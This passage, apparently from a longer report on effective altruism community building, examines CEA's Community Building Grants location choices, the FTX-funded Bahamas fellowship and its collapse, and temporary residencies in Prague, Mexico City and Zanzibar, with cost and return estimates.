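The main reason for the change was a shortage of staff time. The Centre's groups team had been small for years. In 2019, Glass's *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* listed three people, including Glass, and reported that two other organisations had moved away from supporting local organisers. In 2020, the Centre found strong organisers for New York and Cambridge University by advertising the posts openly, but this took a lot of work. Staff were so busy with renewals and enquiries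 that they couldn't recruit in other places with many highly engaged members. With a shorter list, they hoped to recruit in those places and try more intensive support, such as regular one-to-one calls.

### Would the money have done more in Warsaw or Austin?

A commenter thought the Centre's choice of universities made perfect sense but its choice of cities didn't. He argued that large groups had grown because capable people founded them, and that those people would do fine as long as somebody paid them. He wanted the Centre to spend its time on places such as Seattle, Austin, Warsaw, Moscow and Copenhagen, which had many educated people but small groups. He saw no reason why Warsaw or Austin should have much less potential than Prague or Stockholm.

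The Centre agreed with him about their potential. Its staff replied that they had chosen every place except India based on how many engaged people were already there. About half of these places, including the Bay Area, Boston and Oxford, still had no paid organiser, and the Centre wanted to fill those gaps before looking for new places.

Both arguments are about the marginal return, which is what the next grant adds. It can be very different from the average return, a group's total achievement divided by its total cost. Suppose two cities have volunteer-run groups, and a paid organiser costs $60,000 a year. The table shows how many members of each group move into high-impact jobs each year.

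| Paid organisers | Large city | Small city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 |

With one organiser each, the large city's group costs $4,000 per career change and the small city's costs $15,000. But the large city's average includes ten career changes that would have happened without an organiser. The first organiser there adds five, at $12,000 each, while the first in the small city adds three, at $20,000 each. A second organiser in the large city adds only one, at $60,000.

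The funder should therefore pay for one organiser in the large city, then one in the small city, before paying for anyone else. A funder who looked only at averages would put the second organiser in the large city too, because even with two organisers its group costs $7,500 per career change, half as much as the small city's.

These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would support the commenter. If the first organiser in the large city added only two career changes, each change would cost $30,000 and the small city should come first. The example also covers only one year. Over a longer period, a grant might bring a small group to critical mass, and some new members in a large city might have found effective altruism anyway, through a friend or an employer.

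The Centre's reply is most convincing for places such as Boston, which had a large community but no paid organisers. It is less convincing for London and New York, which already had funded organisers and would now also get more of the staff's attention.

Sending other groups to EAIF solved only part of the problem. Someone in Warsaw who was ready to start organising could apply to EAIF for a salary. But if nobody there had thought of applying, someone had to recruit an organiser, and the Centre was reserving its recruiting effort for the 16 key locations.

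Another reader asked why the Centre didn't hire more staff and cover more places. The Centre answered that it first wanted to learn how to support full-time organisers well in a few places, which it thought would let it expand faster later. It also said that it was trying to take only the worthwhile opportunities that suited its staff and strategy.

Some later evidence supports the commenter. In an April 2024 job advert, *CEA is hiring a Community Building Grants Associate*, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that some of the programme's biggest successes had come from "seeding and incubating new groups". They wanted the new employee to develop a scheme for starting groups in promising locations. But the advert doesn't name the groups or compare these successes with the results of grants to established groups.

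### What happened to the universities?

The university programme lasted less than a year. In April 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism handed the funding of organisers at its 17 focus universities to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's new fellowship was open to organisers at any university, not only those 17.

The head of the Centre's groups team said the team had tried to help too many kinds of organiser at once. In a January survey, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated the Centre's support at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for support from other organisations. The Centre had divided its services into more categories, which may have lowered its score. The Centre also worried that it was discouraging others from trying something better by seeming to own the field.

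The net promoter score among city and national organisers (the percentage who would warmly recommend the programme minus the percentage who wouldn't) rose from +28 to +65 in about six months. The team also supported around ten hiring rounds in that time. This suggests that the narrower list helped the Centre give better support. It doesn't show that the right places were on the list, since the survey didn't include organisers in Warsaw.

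The Centre for Effective Altruism later took back responsibility for funding university groups. The EA Infrastructure Fund withdrew from most of these groups because it had been short of capacity for months and thought Open Philanthropy and the Centre could cover them. Open Philanthropy then stopped accepting applications from effective altruism university groups after December 2024 and passed them to the Centre. Open Philanthropy still funded AI safety groups at universities, but stopped paying undergraduates to run them part-time.

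### Why were there no groups from the Bay Area, Boston or Oxford?

By September 2023 the programme was funding 12 national groups, two city groups and one online group, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *How to join the program*. All nine countries from the 2021 list had a grant, but only two of the seven cities did. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026) lists the 11 groups funded in 2026.

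| Place | Key location in May 2021 | Funded in September 2023 | Funded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York, Washington | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Czech Republic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bay Area, Berlin, Boston, Oxford | Yes | No | No |
| London | Yes | UK national group | No |
| India | Growth priority | Yes | AI safety group |
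| Israel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online group | No | Yes | No |

The programme was meant to put strong organisers in the largest communities, but it funded none of the three biggest hubs. The British group may have covered London in 2023, since the Centre named London as a funded location the following April. Germany's grant may have covered some work in Berlin.

The Centre doesn't seem to have explained why the Bay Area, Boston and Oxford were missing. They may not have lost anything after 2021, because none of them had a city grant when the list came out. Being a key location meant only that the Centre hoped to hire there. It may have failed to find anyone suitable, or changed its mind about whether these places needed the programme.

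Oxford's absence from the city list is the easiest to understand. The Centre had funded the group there in 2018 and 2019, but by 2021 its Oxford grant was for the university group, and Open Philanthropy took over that kind of funding in 2022. Boston's student groups at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were also on the university list, so either city could have had paid student organisers without appearing on the city list.

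Capable organisers in the Bay Area had plenty of other jobs to choose from. The Centre had worried in 2018 that the best group leaders would have the most to give up, and this problem should be worst in a hub where many employers want the same people. Demand for a group may also have been lower there. In the 2022 EA Survey, 19 per cent of respondents in the Bay Area belonged to a local group, compared with more than 60 per cent in Washington, Zurich and Oslo. But low membership could also result from having no paid organiser.

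San Francisco still had a group in 2026, but its lead organiser was about to move to Washington for policy work and expected the group to go dormant without a replacement. According to *EA San Francisco Needs a New Lead Organizer*, a minimal version of the role would take less than five hours a week. Many effective altruists had turned from the movement as a whole to AI safety. The organiser saw this as a reason to keep a broader group going, because it could encourage people to work on neglected problems. San Francisco had one of the world's largest communities of effective altruists, but its group relied on a volunteer, while Norway had a funded organisation.

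This isn't necessarily a mistake. Norwegians interested in effective altruism can't get much of what they need from a nearby AI company or shared office, so an organiser there may add more than one in the Bay Area. But the Centre said it chose the key locations by how many engaged people they had, and by that standard the Bay Area should have been near the top.

### City groups or national groups?

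Funding countries instead of cities also raises the question of whether a national group should spend its money on local meetups. One organiser argued that most national groups shouldn't make meetups their main activity. About 1,300 people went to effective altruism events in London between 2016 and 2018, but roughly three-quarters went only once and 10 per cent went four or more times. He thought local groups mostly attract students, recent graduates and newcomers to a city, who are looking for friends. A national group could reach many other people with career advice, professional networks and translations, and could help to start new organisations.

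An analyst of the EA Survey disagreed. In 2020, 69 per cent of the more engaged respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 31 per cent of the less engaged. Respondents also said groups were among their best sources of useful new contacts, level with personal connections and well ahead of the main conferences. The analyst thought long-standing members might underrate groups because they already had the friends and contacts that newcomers still need.

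These figures don't settle whether groups make people more engaged, since engaged people are also more likely to join one. Similarly, the London events could easily be worth the cost even though most visitors never come back, if one person in ten becomes a regular and some regulars change careers. London may also be unusual, since an organiser elsewhere guessed that fewer than a quarter of his group's attendees came only once in a given year.

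A national grant also doesn't always reach the whole country. In September 2026 a full-time organiser in Switzerland wrote that his group was concentrating on making Zurich a hub, with a shared office and new projects, and gave little support to Basel, Bern or Lucerne. He expected the best organisers in smaller cities to leave anyway, and thought it took too much effort to keep their groups alive without them. His colleagues still supported promising organisers there when they appeared.

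He accepted that small cities lose talented people and wanted those who leave to have somewhere to go within Switzerland. This may be a sensible use of one or two salaries, but it repeats the Centre's 2021 choice on a smaller scale and gives people in Bern the same complaint about Zurich that people in Warsaw had about London.

### Why did the Centre stop supporting new places?

According to a hiring advert, in April 2024 the programme was paying more than 20 full-time staff in 14 locations and spending over $2.5 million a year. That is very roughly $125,000 for each full-time post, compared with the $45,000 default in 2018, although some of the money probably covered other expenses. In the advert, the Centre credited its groups with introducing AI safety to someone who later joined Anthropic's technical safety staff, and with helping others find policy jobs or start charities. These are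 good outcomes, but the Centre would naturally choose its best examples for an advert, so readers can't use them to work out what an average grant achieved or whether Sweden was a better choice than Poland.

In a fuller version of the job description, *Community Building Grants Associate*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff said they were uncertain about the programme's vision and might drop the plan to start new groups.

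Two years later the Centre decided to shrink its role. In March 2026 Naomi N announced that staff at EA Funds would take over evaluating grants. EA Funds had rejoined the Centre in 2025 and also runs EAIF. The Centre would continue to fund existing groups but end most of its other support, including regular check-ins and the grantees' retreat in its current form. Organisers took over the group calls and the shared chat. The programme was already closed to new applicants and would stay closed.

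The Centre wanted to put its staff time into projects that could grow more easily. Its model was EAGx, a series of conferences that follow a standard format in many cities. Staff had tried to write a similar playbook for local groups and failed, partly because the best groups did such different things. They also found that a group's impact was "strongly contingent on the quality of its leadership". They concluded that most of the programme's value came from the grants, and hoped to keep most of that value by continuing to fund groups.

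The finding about leaders casts some doubt on the 2021 list. If the leader matters most, a funder who starts by choosing cities may pass over an excellent organiser in Warsaw and hire a mediocre one in Berlin. Choosing places first makes more sense if larger communities also have more good candidates, which is plausible. But the Bay Area has many possible candidates, and it received no grant.

Closing the programme makes it harder to act on that finding. The Centre reviews each renewal, so it can still stop funding a group whose good leader has left, but it can't use this programme to fund a better leader somewhere else. This brings back the lock-in that staff worried about in 2018, and it now affects whole countries.

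Some grantees had asked for more support, not less. The Centre for Effective Altruism accepted that recruiting and keeping good organisers might now be harder, and that grantees would understand less about how funders made decisions. One reader suspected that the Centre was undervaluing things that are hard to measure, because leaders often need encouragement and someone to hold them accountable.

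The one detailed account by a grantee suggests that the Centre was right to end some of its support but may regret ending the rest. *My experience as a full-time EA community builder in NYC* describes making little use of calls with the programme's manager, but benefiting a lot from the salary and from getting to know other organisers, online and at retreats. Organisers can run their own chat fairly easily, but a retreat needs money and someone to plan it. When the Centre made its announcement, people outside it were already working on a broader event to replace the old one.

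The handover then ran into a staffing problem. The director of EA Funds wanted one person to lead both EAIF and the Community Building Grants, with separate money for each, and set a spring 2026 application deadline. The job was still open that summer, when the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* invited applications until 10 August. The EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants*, last updated on 4 September, still described the programme as closed to new groups.

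Other money has become available, though much of it is for narrower work. In summer 2026 Coefficient Giving funded some groups directly to help people into effective careers, on condition that they didn't spend the money on general community building. The Swiss organiser estimated that there were 40 to 50 full-time paid organisers worldwide, in about 25 groups. In 2018 the Centre had imagined reaching about 50 within a few years.

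## What happened to the FTX-funded hub in the Bahamas?

In late 2021 FTX tried something similar to the EA Hotel, but with far more money. It paid effective altruists to live for a few months in Nassau, the capital of the Bahamas, where it had just moved its headquarters.

FTX ran an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies such as bitcoin. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took up effective altruism as a student, and the company said its goal was to make money for effective causes. It left Hong Kong in 2021 after China outlawed crypto trading, according to MIT Sloan's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (2024). Chow's *After FTX Implosion, Bahamian Tech Entrepreneurs Try to Pick Up the Pieces* (2023) explains that the Bahamas had passed a law in December 2020 that let exchanges apply for a licence, and that companies there paid no tax on income or capital gains. By September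 2021 FTX had registered under the new law and 50 employees had asked to transfer, according to Blockworks' *FTX to Establish 'Substantial Presence' in the Bahamas*.

FTX went to Nassau for the regulation, and other effective altruists were supposed to follow. GiveWell had moved to San Francisco partly to be near a foundation, but that city already had donors, jobs and friends. In Nassau, FTX would have to provide nearly all of these.

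### The offer

FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021), posted on the EA Forum on 25 October, invited applications from people who already had effective altruist jobs or projects they could do from the Bahamas. FTX would pay for travel, up to six months' housing and a shared office, and give each fellow $10,000. It planned to take 10 to 25 people in the first round, starting in January. People who didn't need a fellowship but wanted to visit could fill in a second form.

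Caroline Ellison, who helped run FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research, answered questions under the post. She thought the fellowship might suit people writing a doctorate, founders who wanted a change of routine, and group organisers who wanted to work alongside each other. When one reader complained that $10,000 was low pay, others pointed out that most fellows would keep their normal salaries, since the fellowship was mainly for people to do their existing work from the Bahamas.

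Someone also asked why effective altruists should build a community in the Bahamas. Ellison said FTX was there because of the friendly regulation, and she thought many more crypto companies might follow. She said the country was also small enough that effective altruists could become fairly influential if a lot of them moved there. She also mentioned low taxes, beaches and easy travel to the United States. Linch, a Forum user who worked at Rethink Priorities, argued that the movement needed more capable people and a clearer strategy, and that a community near its richest company seemed a reasonable way to get both.

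### What worried people at the time?

Ellison herself said that housing in the Bahamas was expensive, crime was high and public transport wasn't great, similar to people's complaints about the Bay Area. Commenters said little about crime but argued at length about food prices. A friend of Linch's had found groceries and restaurants 20 to 50 per cent more expensive than in the Bay Area, while a price-comparison website listed groceries in Nassau as about 22 per cent cheaper than in San Francisco. The commenter who cited the website eventually guessed that food cost about the same in both places.

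FTX was paying the rent, so this mattered less than the length of the argument suggests. Spread over six months, the stipend came to about $1,670 a month for food and everything else. Linch still offered to find extra money for any fellow who couldn't afford to come, and to pay it personally if nobody else would.

Ian David Moss raised a more serious worry, that newcomers and locals could become two groups that "basically don't interact", as often happens with universities and the towns around them. He wanted the community to include Bahamians. Another reader thought fellows who came and went would cause little conflict, since they would be much like tourists. But if they settled and tried to shape local politics, opponents could easily present the dispute as Bahamians against outsiders. This was a problem for Ellison's argument, because effective altruists could hardly gain influence in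 the country without settling there.

Another commenter called the idea "insanely tone-deaf" for a movement that claimed to be morally serious. Linch agreed that it looked funny from the outside, but didn't think appearances were what held the movement back.

FTX itself had hired 40 Bahamians by January 2022 and gave generously to local causes, according to Chow. But IOL's *FTX's Bahamas crypto empire* reports that tickets for its conference that April started at $3,000, and that guests partied in casinos where Bahamians weren't allowed to gamble. When FTX later failed, a reporter interviewed in Fortune's *Inside FTX's crypto empire in the Bahamas* (2022) was surprised by how many people in the country had never heard of it. These reports are about the company, though, so they are little help in judging whether the fellows made local friends.

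### How many people came, and what did they get from it?

There doesn't seem to be a published headcount. The best account is *Some intuitions about fellowship programs* by Joel Becker, who ran the programme for fellows and visitors, according to David Chee's interview with him for Manifold Markets, a prediction market website. Becker says the programme hosted more than 30 people for about half its length. The total must have been higher, since people came and went. Ellison had expected the community to be fullest from late January to late May 2022.

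Five people from Manifold were among them. One of the team later called the visit "trajectory-changing" and compared it favourably with Y Combinator, the start-up programme. They had met other teams working on similar things, swapped ideas and code, and made friends they were still in touch with more than half a year later. Becker started using Manifold after meeting the team in Nassau, and soon topped its leaderboard.

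Becker thought the number of participants mattered enormously, and that each person benefited much more when there were 35 than when there were 25. With fewer than 25, he almost never saw most of the group get together spontaneously, but this became far more common at around 30. When he ranked participants' stories of how the programme had helped them, roughly the top 30 all came from times with more than 30 people.

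A commenter suggested the number of possible pairs as the explanation. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 people make 300 pairs and 35 make 595. This explains why a bigger group is better, but not why Becker saw a jump, because the number of pairs increases smoothly.

A jump could occur if an activity needs several people at the same time. Suppose a gathering in the common room needs at least ten people, and each resident has a 30 per cent chance of being free and in the mood. Enough people would turn up on about 19 per cent of evenings with 25 residents, and on about 64 per cent with 35. The ten extra people turn an occasional gathering into one that residents can count on, which makes them more likely to come.

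Becker's ranking of the stories is also hard to explain by headcount alone. If the programme had averaged 36 people in its busy half and 20 in its quiet half, about ten of the best 29 stories should have come from the quiet half, in proportion to the time people spent there, but Becker found none. However, the stories weren't independent of each other, since one successful team can account for several. Becker also judged them himself, and people may have been more productive in the busy months because they had settled in by then. He accepted that the first few weeks might have been an exception, since everything was new.

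Becker admitted that he had resisted supplying shared basics like water and detergent for too long, because he didn't think they were the organisers' job and expected the requests would never end. One visitor remembered feeling helpless about finding drinking water and being told not to take too much from the gym's cooler. Participants also didn't know when others would arrive or leave, so they could miss the people they most wanted to meet. Becker thought organisers needed a plan for medical care, since being ill in a foreign country is hard. He worked almost around the clock and found this difficult after about five months.

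Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organiser and from people who replied to thank him. Fellows who had a dull or lonely time had little reason to comment, and nobody seems to have compared the fellows with applicants who stayed at home. Even Becker left open the possibility that such programmes aren't worth running.

### What did it cost?

FTX doesn't seem to have published a budget for the fellowship. The only total in the original discussion was "a few million" dollars, from a commenter who said he had made the number up.

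The advertised terms allow a rough estimate of the cost. Stipends for 25 fellows would come to $250,000. If housing cost $3,000 a month per fellow for six months and flights cost $1,000 per fellow, the total would be $725,000 before the office, food, visitors and Becker's salary. The full cost could therefore have been a few million dollars, but the housing figure is an assumption.

FTX spent far more on itself. The company, its senior executives and Bankman-Fried's parents bought at least 19 properties for nearly $121 million, according to Koh's *Bankman-Fried's FTX, parents bought Bahamas property worth $121 million*. Seven flats in one luxury resort cost almost $72 million, so the average flat cost about 14 times this report's estimate for the first round of fellows. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers put the total for senior staff's homes and holiday properties higher, at $300 million, according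 to ABI's *Bankman-Fried's FTX, Senior Staff, Parents Bought Bahamas Property Worth $300 Million*. Business Insider found in court filings that the company also spent $6.9 million on meals and entertainment in nine months of 2022.

These sums mostly paid for homes and comforts for FTX's executives and staff, though people sometimes treat them as the cost of the effective altruist hub. The two budgets may have overlapped a little, since some fellows may have eaten FTX's food or stayed in its flats.

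In *Behind the scenes of how 'effective altruism' went to die* (Chow, 2024), a former FTX employee who had joined because she believed in effective altruism describes growing lonely in Nassau, where she couldn't get away from her colleagues. Another says colleagues became "your friends, enemies, roommates, and your social circle". mingyuan had feared the same for MIRI's staff if they moved somewhere rural. A fellow with a job in London and a return ticket could leave much more easily than someone who worked for FTX.

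### What did the collapse end?

In November 2022, customers learned how closely FTX was tied to Alameda and tried to withdraw billions of dollars, which FTX couldn't pay. It had lent Alameda more than half of its $16 billion in deposits, according to a newspaper report cited in The Scientist's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the following month, and he was soon in the United States facing charges of fraud and money laundering.

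The collapse probably stranded few fellows, because the busiest part of the programme had ended months earlier. *Update from the EA residency in Zanzibar* dates the fellowship to the beginning of 2022 and suggests that it may have been the first effective altruist residency. In June, someone asked on the original post whether the fellowships were still running, and the thread contains no answer. It isn't clear whether anyone was still in Nassau on a fellowship in November, or whether FTX had firm plans for another round.

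The collapse ended any chance of a hub in the Bahamas. The FTX Foundation shut down, and FTX's staff no longer had a reason to be in Nassau. A $60 million campus that Bankman-Fried had started to build lay empty. Chow reports that dozens of Bahamians lost their jobs, and according to The Tribune, a local newspaper, one Nassau resort was owed almost $600,000. The fellows could go home, but Bahamians had to live with the damage to their country's reputation.

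The damage to effective altruism was much greater outside the Bahamas. FTX's main grant fund, the Future Fund, started in February 2022 and had already given more than $190 million, including money for the Centre for Effective Altruism. People had expected FTX to provide up to 40 per cent of that year's effective altruist grants aimed at humanity's long-term future, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). The fund's staff resigned and apologised to the people they had supported (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*). Non-profits then had to look for other donors to replace millions of dollars that FTX had promised them (Deccan Herald, *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*).

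Plans for new places were especially vulnerable to funding losses. A team in Berlin had wanted to open a large shared house for effective altruists. A fall in crypto prices earlier in 2022 had already left it with only enough money for eight to ten bedrooms, so it delayed the launch and planned to apply for more funding. After FTX failed, the team stopped work on the house because it decided that the movement's remaining money should go to keeping existing projects going.

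That was a reasonable decision, and it shows how a shortage can affect new hubs more than old ones. Suppose funders have $100 million a year and existing organisations need $50 million of it to keep going, which leaves $50 million for new projects. If a donor who gives $40 million of the total disappears and the funders protect existing organisations, only $10 million is left for new projects. A 40 per cent fall in total funding has then cut the money for new projects by 80 per cent.

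### The danger of relying on one sponsor

FTX gave people a reason to come to Nassau, paid for their travel and housed them. When it went bankrupt, the hub lost all three. Some other companies nearby also depended on FTX, which rented space to crypto firms that wanted to be close to its success.

Some people had considered the risk that FTX would collapse, though its customers and most of its admirers didn't expect it to. Jonas V, who lost some of his savings in the bankruptcy, checked his old predictions afterwards. He had estimated a 10 per cent chance each year that FTX would fail and that its investors, the Future Fund and possibly its customers would lose all their money. If that was right, a hub that couldn't survive without FTX had only a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years (0.9^5).

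Having several sponsors makes a hub less likely to lose all its support at once, but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose one organisation provides the jobs, another the grants and a third the housing, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single sponsor that provides everything, but the chance of losing at least one is 27 per cent. Separate sponsors are therefore safer only if the hub can cope for a while without one of them. Berkeley probably could, since someone who loses a grant there can look for a job at an AI company, and someone whose office closes can try another.

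The Kanoo Innovation Hub, a local programme for Bahamian technology and crypto entrepreneurs, survived FTX's collapse. FTX had been about to invest in it just before failing, and the money never came, but Davinia Bain, one of the organisers, told Chow that the programme had never based its finances on FTX. More than 30 entrepreneurs were still taking part in March 2023. Bain wanted more Bahamian companies in the industry so that the industry wouldn't depend on one or two large ones.

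The Bahamas hub is therefore weak evidence against new hubs in general. It failed because it lost its sponsor within about a year of the first announcement, before anyone could see whether low attendance, conflict between fellows and Bahamians, or the expense of Nassau would become serious problems. The same bankruptcy would have badly hurt a hub in Boston if FTX had been paying for everything there. Funders can learn more from the Bahamas hub about how to pay for a hub than about where to put one.

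### Would people have stayed?

The rush to the Bahamas had encouraged the writers who compared 21 possible hubs, and the number and quality of applications had pleasantly surprised Ellison. But applicants were agreeing only to a few free months abroad, and most would keep their jobs. Summer is also hurricane season, and Ellison had told Yudkowsky that the best time to visit was probably February to April, when the weather is good.

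The subsidy could determine whether a fellow gains by going to Nassau. In the earlier example, a hub has 300 people, each worth $100 a year to every other member, so six months there is worth about $15,000 in company. Six months among 35 fellows is worth $1,700, so a fellow who goes to Nassau gives up about $13,000. But the fellow also gets $10,000 and, if they can give up a room in Berkeley, saves about $10,000 in rent, which makes the trip worthwhile. If FTX stops paying and rents are similar in the two places, the fellow does better by going back.

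This probably undervalues the months in Nassau, when people worked and spent their evenings together and met many new people. But that benefit may also fade. Becker guessed, without much confidence, that each participant's returns started to diminish after three months. FTX could have kept the hub lively by continually bringing in new people, but then the community would have needed FTX's money indefinitely.

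FTX itself was the best hope for a permanent hub. It had about 300 staff, and effective altruists who worked there would have had a reason to stay after any fellowship ended. If other crypto companies had followed, as Ellison expected, people could have changed jobs without leaving the island. But even a successful crypto industry would have created few jobs for people researching malaria or AI safety, who would still have needed remote jobs or grants.

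Better evidence would have been fellows starting to pay their own rent, or an unrelated organisation opening an office in Nassau. One doctor in Ottawa did ask about schools, dentists and babysitters, but she and her husband were thinking of bringing their two children only for the winter.

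## Can a hub that lasts a few months do the work of a permanent one?

Within about a year of the Bahamas fellowship, organisers ran residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar, and others planned one in Cape Town. The organisers invited people to come for up to three months and get to know each other, without asking them to relocate.

The Prague organisers gave the fullest explanation of the model. In May 2022 they had run a conference planned for more than 500 people, CZEA's *EAGxPrague 2022* (2022), and they thought it was a shame that everyone left after a weekend. In *Announcing the Prague Fall Season*, they pointed out that people already arrange extra meetings around the big conferences in London and San Francisco, but few stay long because they don't know who else will be there and have nowhere to work. If everyone knows that autumn is the time to be in Prague, people who come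 then will find each other. Coming early or alone risks a dull month at worst, which is much less than moving the whole community would risk.

The organisers hoped other cities would choose seasons too, perhaps with the Bay Area's in winter. People could then live wherever they liked and spend part of each year in a hub.

One reader worried that subsidised hubs would only take people from each other, much as American states outbid each other for companies. The reader guessed, though, that the hubs would mostly attract people without one, and suggested giving those people priority. The leader of a small group far from any hub replied that they had applied for that reason. They wanted some time among other effective altruists and weren't thinking of moving. A temporary hub gives people like this some of the benefits of a permanent one without their local group losing its organiser.

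| | Prague | Mexico City | Zanzibar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September–December 2022 | 1 November 2022–30 January 2023 | 15 January–31 March 2023 |
| Longer stays | 25–27 residents | 11 fellows | About 15–18 residents |
| Visitors | More than 300 | 91 | No published count |
| Funding | FTX among the prospects | FTX Future Fund regrant | Daniel Yu, a technology founder |
| Published cost | None | $332,596 | None |

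### Prague already had a community

Before the season began, Prague had about 20 people working full-time at organisations connected to effective altruism and about a hundred in the wider community. The organisers wanted the season to add an average of 30 to 60 people staying for longer periods.

Irena Kotíková of Epistea, the organisation that ran the season, described the results in a 2023 talk, *A New Model for Global Community Building*. The 27 residents stayed for 9.2 weeks on average. That averages about 21 residents at a time over the planned 12 weeks, below the target unless long-term visitors made up the difference. But the season's building, a villa called Fixed Point, had 55 to 60 people at its busiest. That is well above the 30 or so at which the Bahamas organiser thought people started getting together spontaneously, and Prague could reach that number partly with people who already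 lived there.

The season also had more than 70 events. The largest were four workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality, with 137 participants. Kingsley (2025) writes in *2022 Czech Workshops* that they were the Center's first regular workshops since the pandemic lockdowns and that they helped to refine its later programmes.

Kotíková openly described the problems. The team decided in May to open in September and had to set up the programme, the organisation and the building at the same time, so one was always neglected. The organisers found it hard to keep the conversation stimulating for a varied group whose members kept changing. Residents wanted clearer guidance on what was expected of them, and the organisers felt lucky to have avoided serious conflicts, because they hadn't prepared well for any. A seasonal hub has to explain its customs to each new group, whereas newcomers to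 a permanent hub can learn them from people who are already there.

The best evidence of something lasting comes from Prague. Fixed Point was still open in May 2023 and was moving from subsidised places to paid membership (*Announcing the Prague community space*, 2023). Epistea then announced a second season for that autumn (*Announcing the Prague Fall Season 2023 and the Epistea Residency Program*, 2023). This time it asked participants to help pay for the building, and it replaced the open-ended residency with places for six to ten teams, each of which had to produce something within ten weeks.

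However, much of this may have happened without the season. The Czech community had run its own space since 2016 and was outgrowing it, and Epistea dates from 2019. The season probably helped an existing hub grow faster, which is easier than starting one. There doesn't seem to be a published account of what the 2022 residents went on to do.

### What did $333,000 buy in Mexico City?

The Mexico City organisers published far more about their results. Sandra Malagon's announcement, *Mexico EA Fellowship* (2022), offered about 20 fellowships for the full three months and 15 places for visitors staying two to four weeks. Participants got a free room, a desk, and breakfast and lunch on weekdays. Fellows were to spend four to eight hours a month on work such as giving university talks and mentoring students. The programme overlapped with a regional effective altruism conference in January.

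The programme hosted 102 people from 25 countries, only 11 of them as fellows. It cost $332,596, or $3,261 per participant. The organisers put the weekly cost of hosting someone at about $602, excluding flights. That is exactly the cost without flights divided by 35 places over 13 weeks, so it may be the weekly cost of a place, whether or not anyone was using it. The organisers also said that people stayed for about four weeks on average, which puts the cost of each week someone actually spent there at about $670, again excluding flights.

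Either figure is about twice what the EA Hotel spends on a resident.

The organisers considered new connections the most valuable result. They counted 714, at about $466 each, compared with $225 at a regional conference. They argued that people who live together for weeks form closer ties than people who meet over a weekend. That is plausible, but the count is rough. It is exactly seven for each of the 102 participants, which suggests that the organisers applied a survey average to everyone. Only about 40 people seem to have answered the survey, and those who made few connections had less reason to answer. If two participants each named the other, the total also counts their connection twice.

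Even an exact count of connections wouldn't show whether the money was well spent. If one connection in a hundred led to a good project that wouldn't otherwise have existed, the programme produced about seven projects, at $47,000 each. If only one in a thousand did, the programme probably produced one project or none. A reader asked whether the connections had led to any concrete actions, but no one in the discussion answered.

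The satisfaction scores are even less informative. About 42 per cent of respondents gave the highest possible score when asked how likely they were to recommend the fellowship to a friend. One participant said they gave a high score because any of their friends would love a free month in Mexico City, but that they were less satisfied themselves. In the same survey, 40 per cent said they would consider moving to Mexico City if it had an established hub, but that is little evidence of whether one could form there.

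The same participant had expected the programme to help the Mexican community, but most residents weren't Mexican and many hardly met any Mexicans. The participant calculated that the money could have paid eight full-time organisers in Latin America for a year. Malagon replied that funders had enough money at the time for both the programme and the organisers. She also explained that the team had cancelled its public events in the city because of FTX's collapse, and that the programme had always aimed to connect Latin Americans with people elsewhere, which it did.

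Her point about funding fairly defends the decision in 2022, but it doesn't help a funder with less money who has to choose between a residency and local organisers. The participant suggested going back after eight months to see whether the Mexican community had changed. That would have been much better evidence than the survey, but nobody seems to have published such a follow-up.

### Zanzibar and the office that never opened

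Zanzibar's residency was for people working to improve lives in Africa, especially those with roots there. *Call for applications for Zanzibar residency* (2022) offered up to 20 people free housing and an office for ten weeks. The organisers, from a group in Nairobi, also promised a living stipend, Swahili classes and help with travel for those who needed it. Daniel Yu, founder of the African technology company Wasoko, guaranteed the funding. He had recently moved to the island and opened an office there. Like the Bahamas fellowship, the residency depended on one company founder, but FTX's bankruptcy didn't disrupt it.

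Residents worked remotely in the mornings and usually had about three hours of talks or group activities in the afternoons. At the end, one of the organisers described plans for a group in Zanzibar and a self-sustaining group for the whole continent. It isn't clear whether either group started. The organiser called Fumba, the town where residents stayed, "the perfect compromise", but one resident thought the town was probably what people had disliked most. The resident suggested judging effective altruism in Africa by its permanent groups in cities such as Abuja and Nairobi. That seems right, because 18 people can all have a good time and then fly home to different countries without leaving a community behind.

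The Cape Town plan was to rent an office for about 25 people for a six-month trial. It would have given priority to people from poorer countries without a hub, and to people escaping a northern winter. If the trial went well, the organisers imagined an office for 75 to 100 people by 2035, and for twice as many people between October and February.

One local reader, who had helped start a pan-African start-up programme in Cape Town, thought these aims conflicted. The programme's team later decided that the city had been good for their own lives but worse for the programme's mission. Cape Town's start-ups tend to expand to Britain or the United States, while companies that spread across Africa more often begin in Nigeria. Someone who had lived with Lagos's power cuts replied that an office there would be expensive to run because it would need its own electricity.

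The office never opened. In July 2023 its organiser explained that they hadn't had time to run a project of that size, since the residencies they had attended needed several staff. The Mexico City residency was also recruiting similar people for the same months, with a stronger team and a more established community, and the organiser didn't want to compete with it. Less money was available by then too. The organiser still wasn't sure that the residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar had been cost-effective, and wanted more data before anyone ran another.

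### Can a week together change who works with whom?

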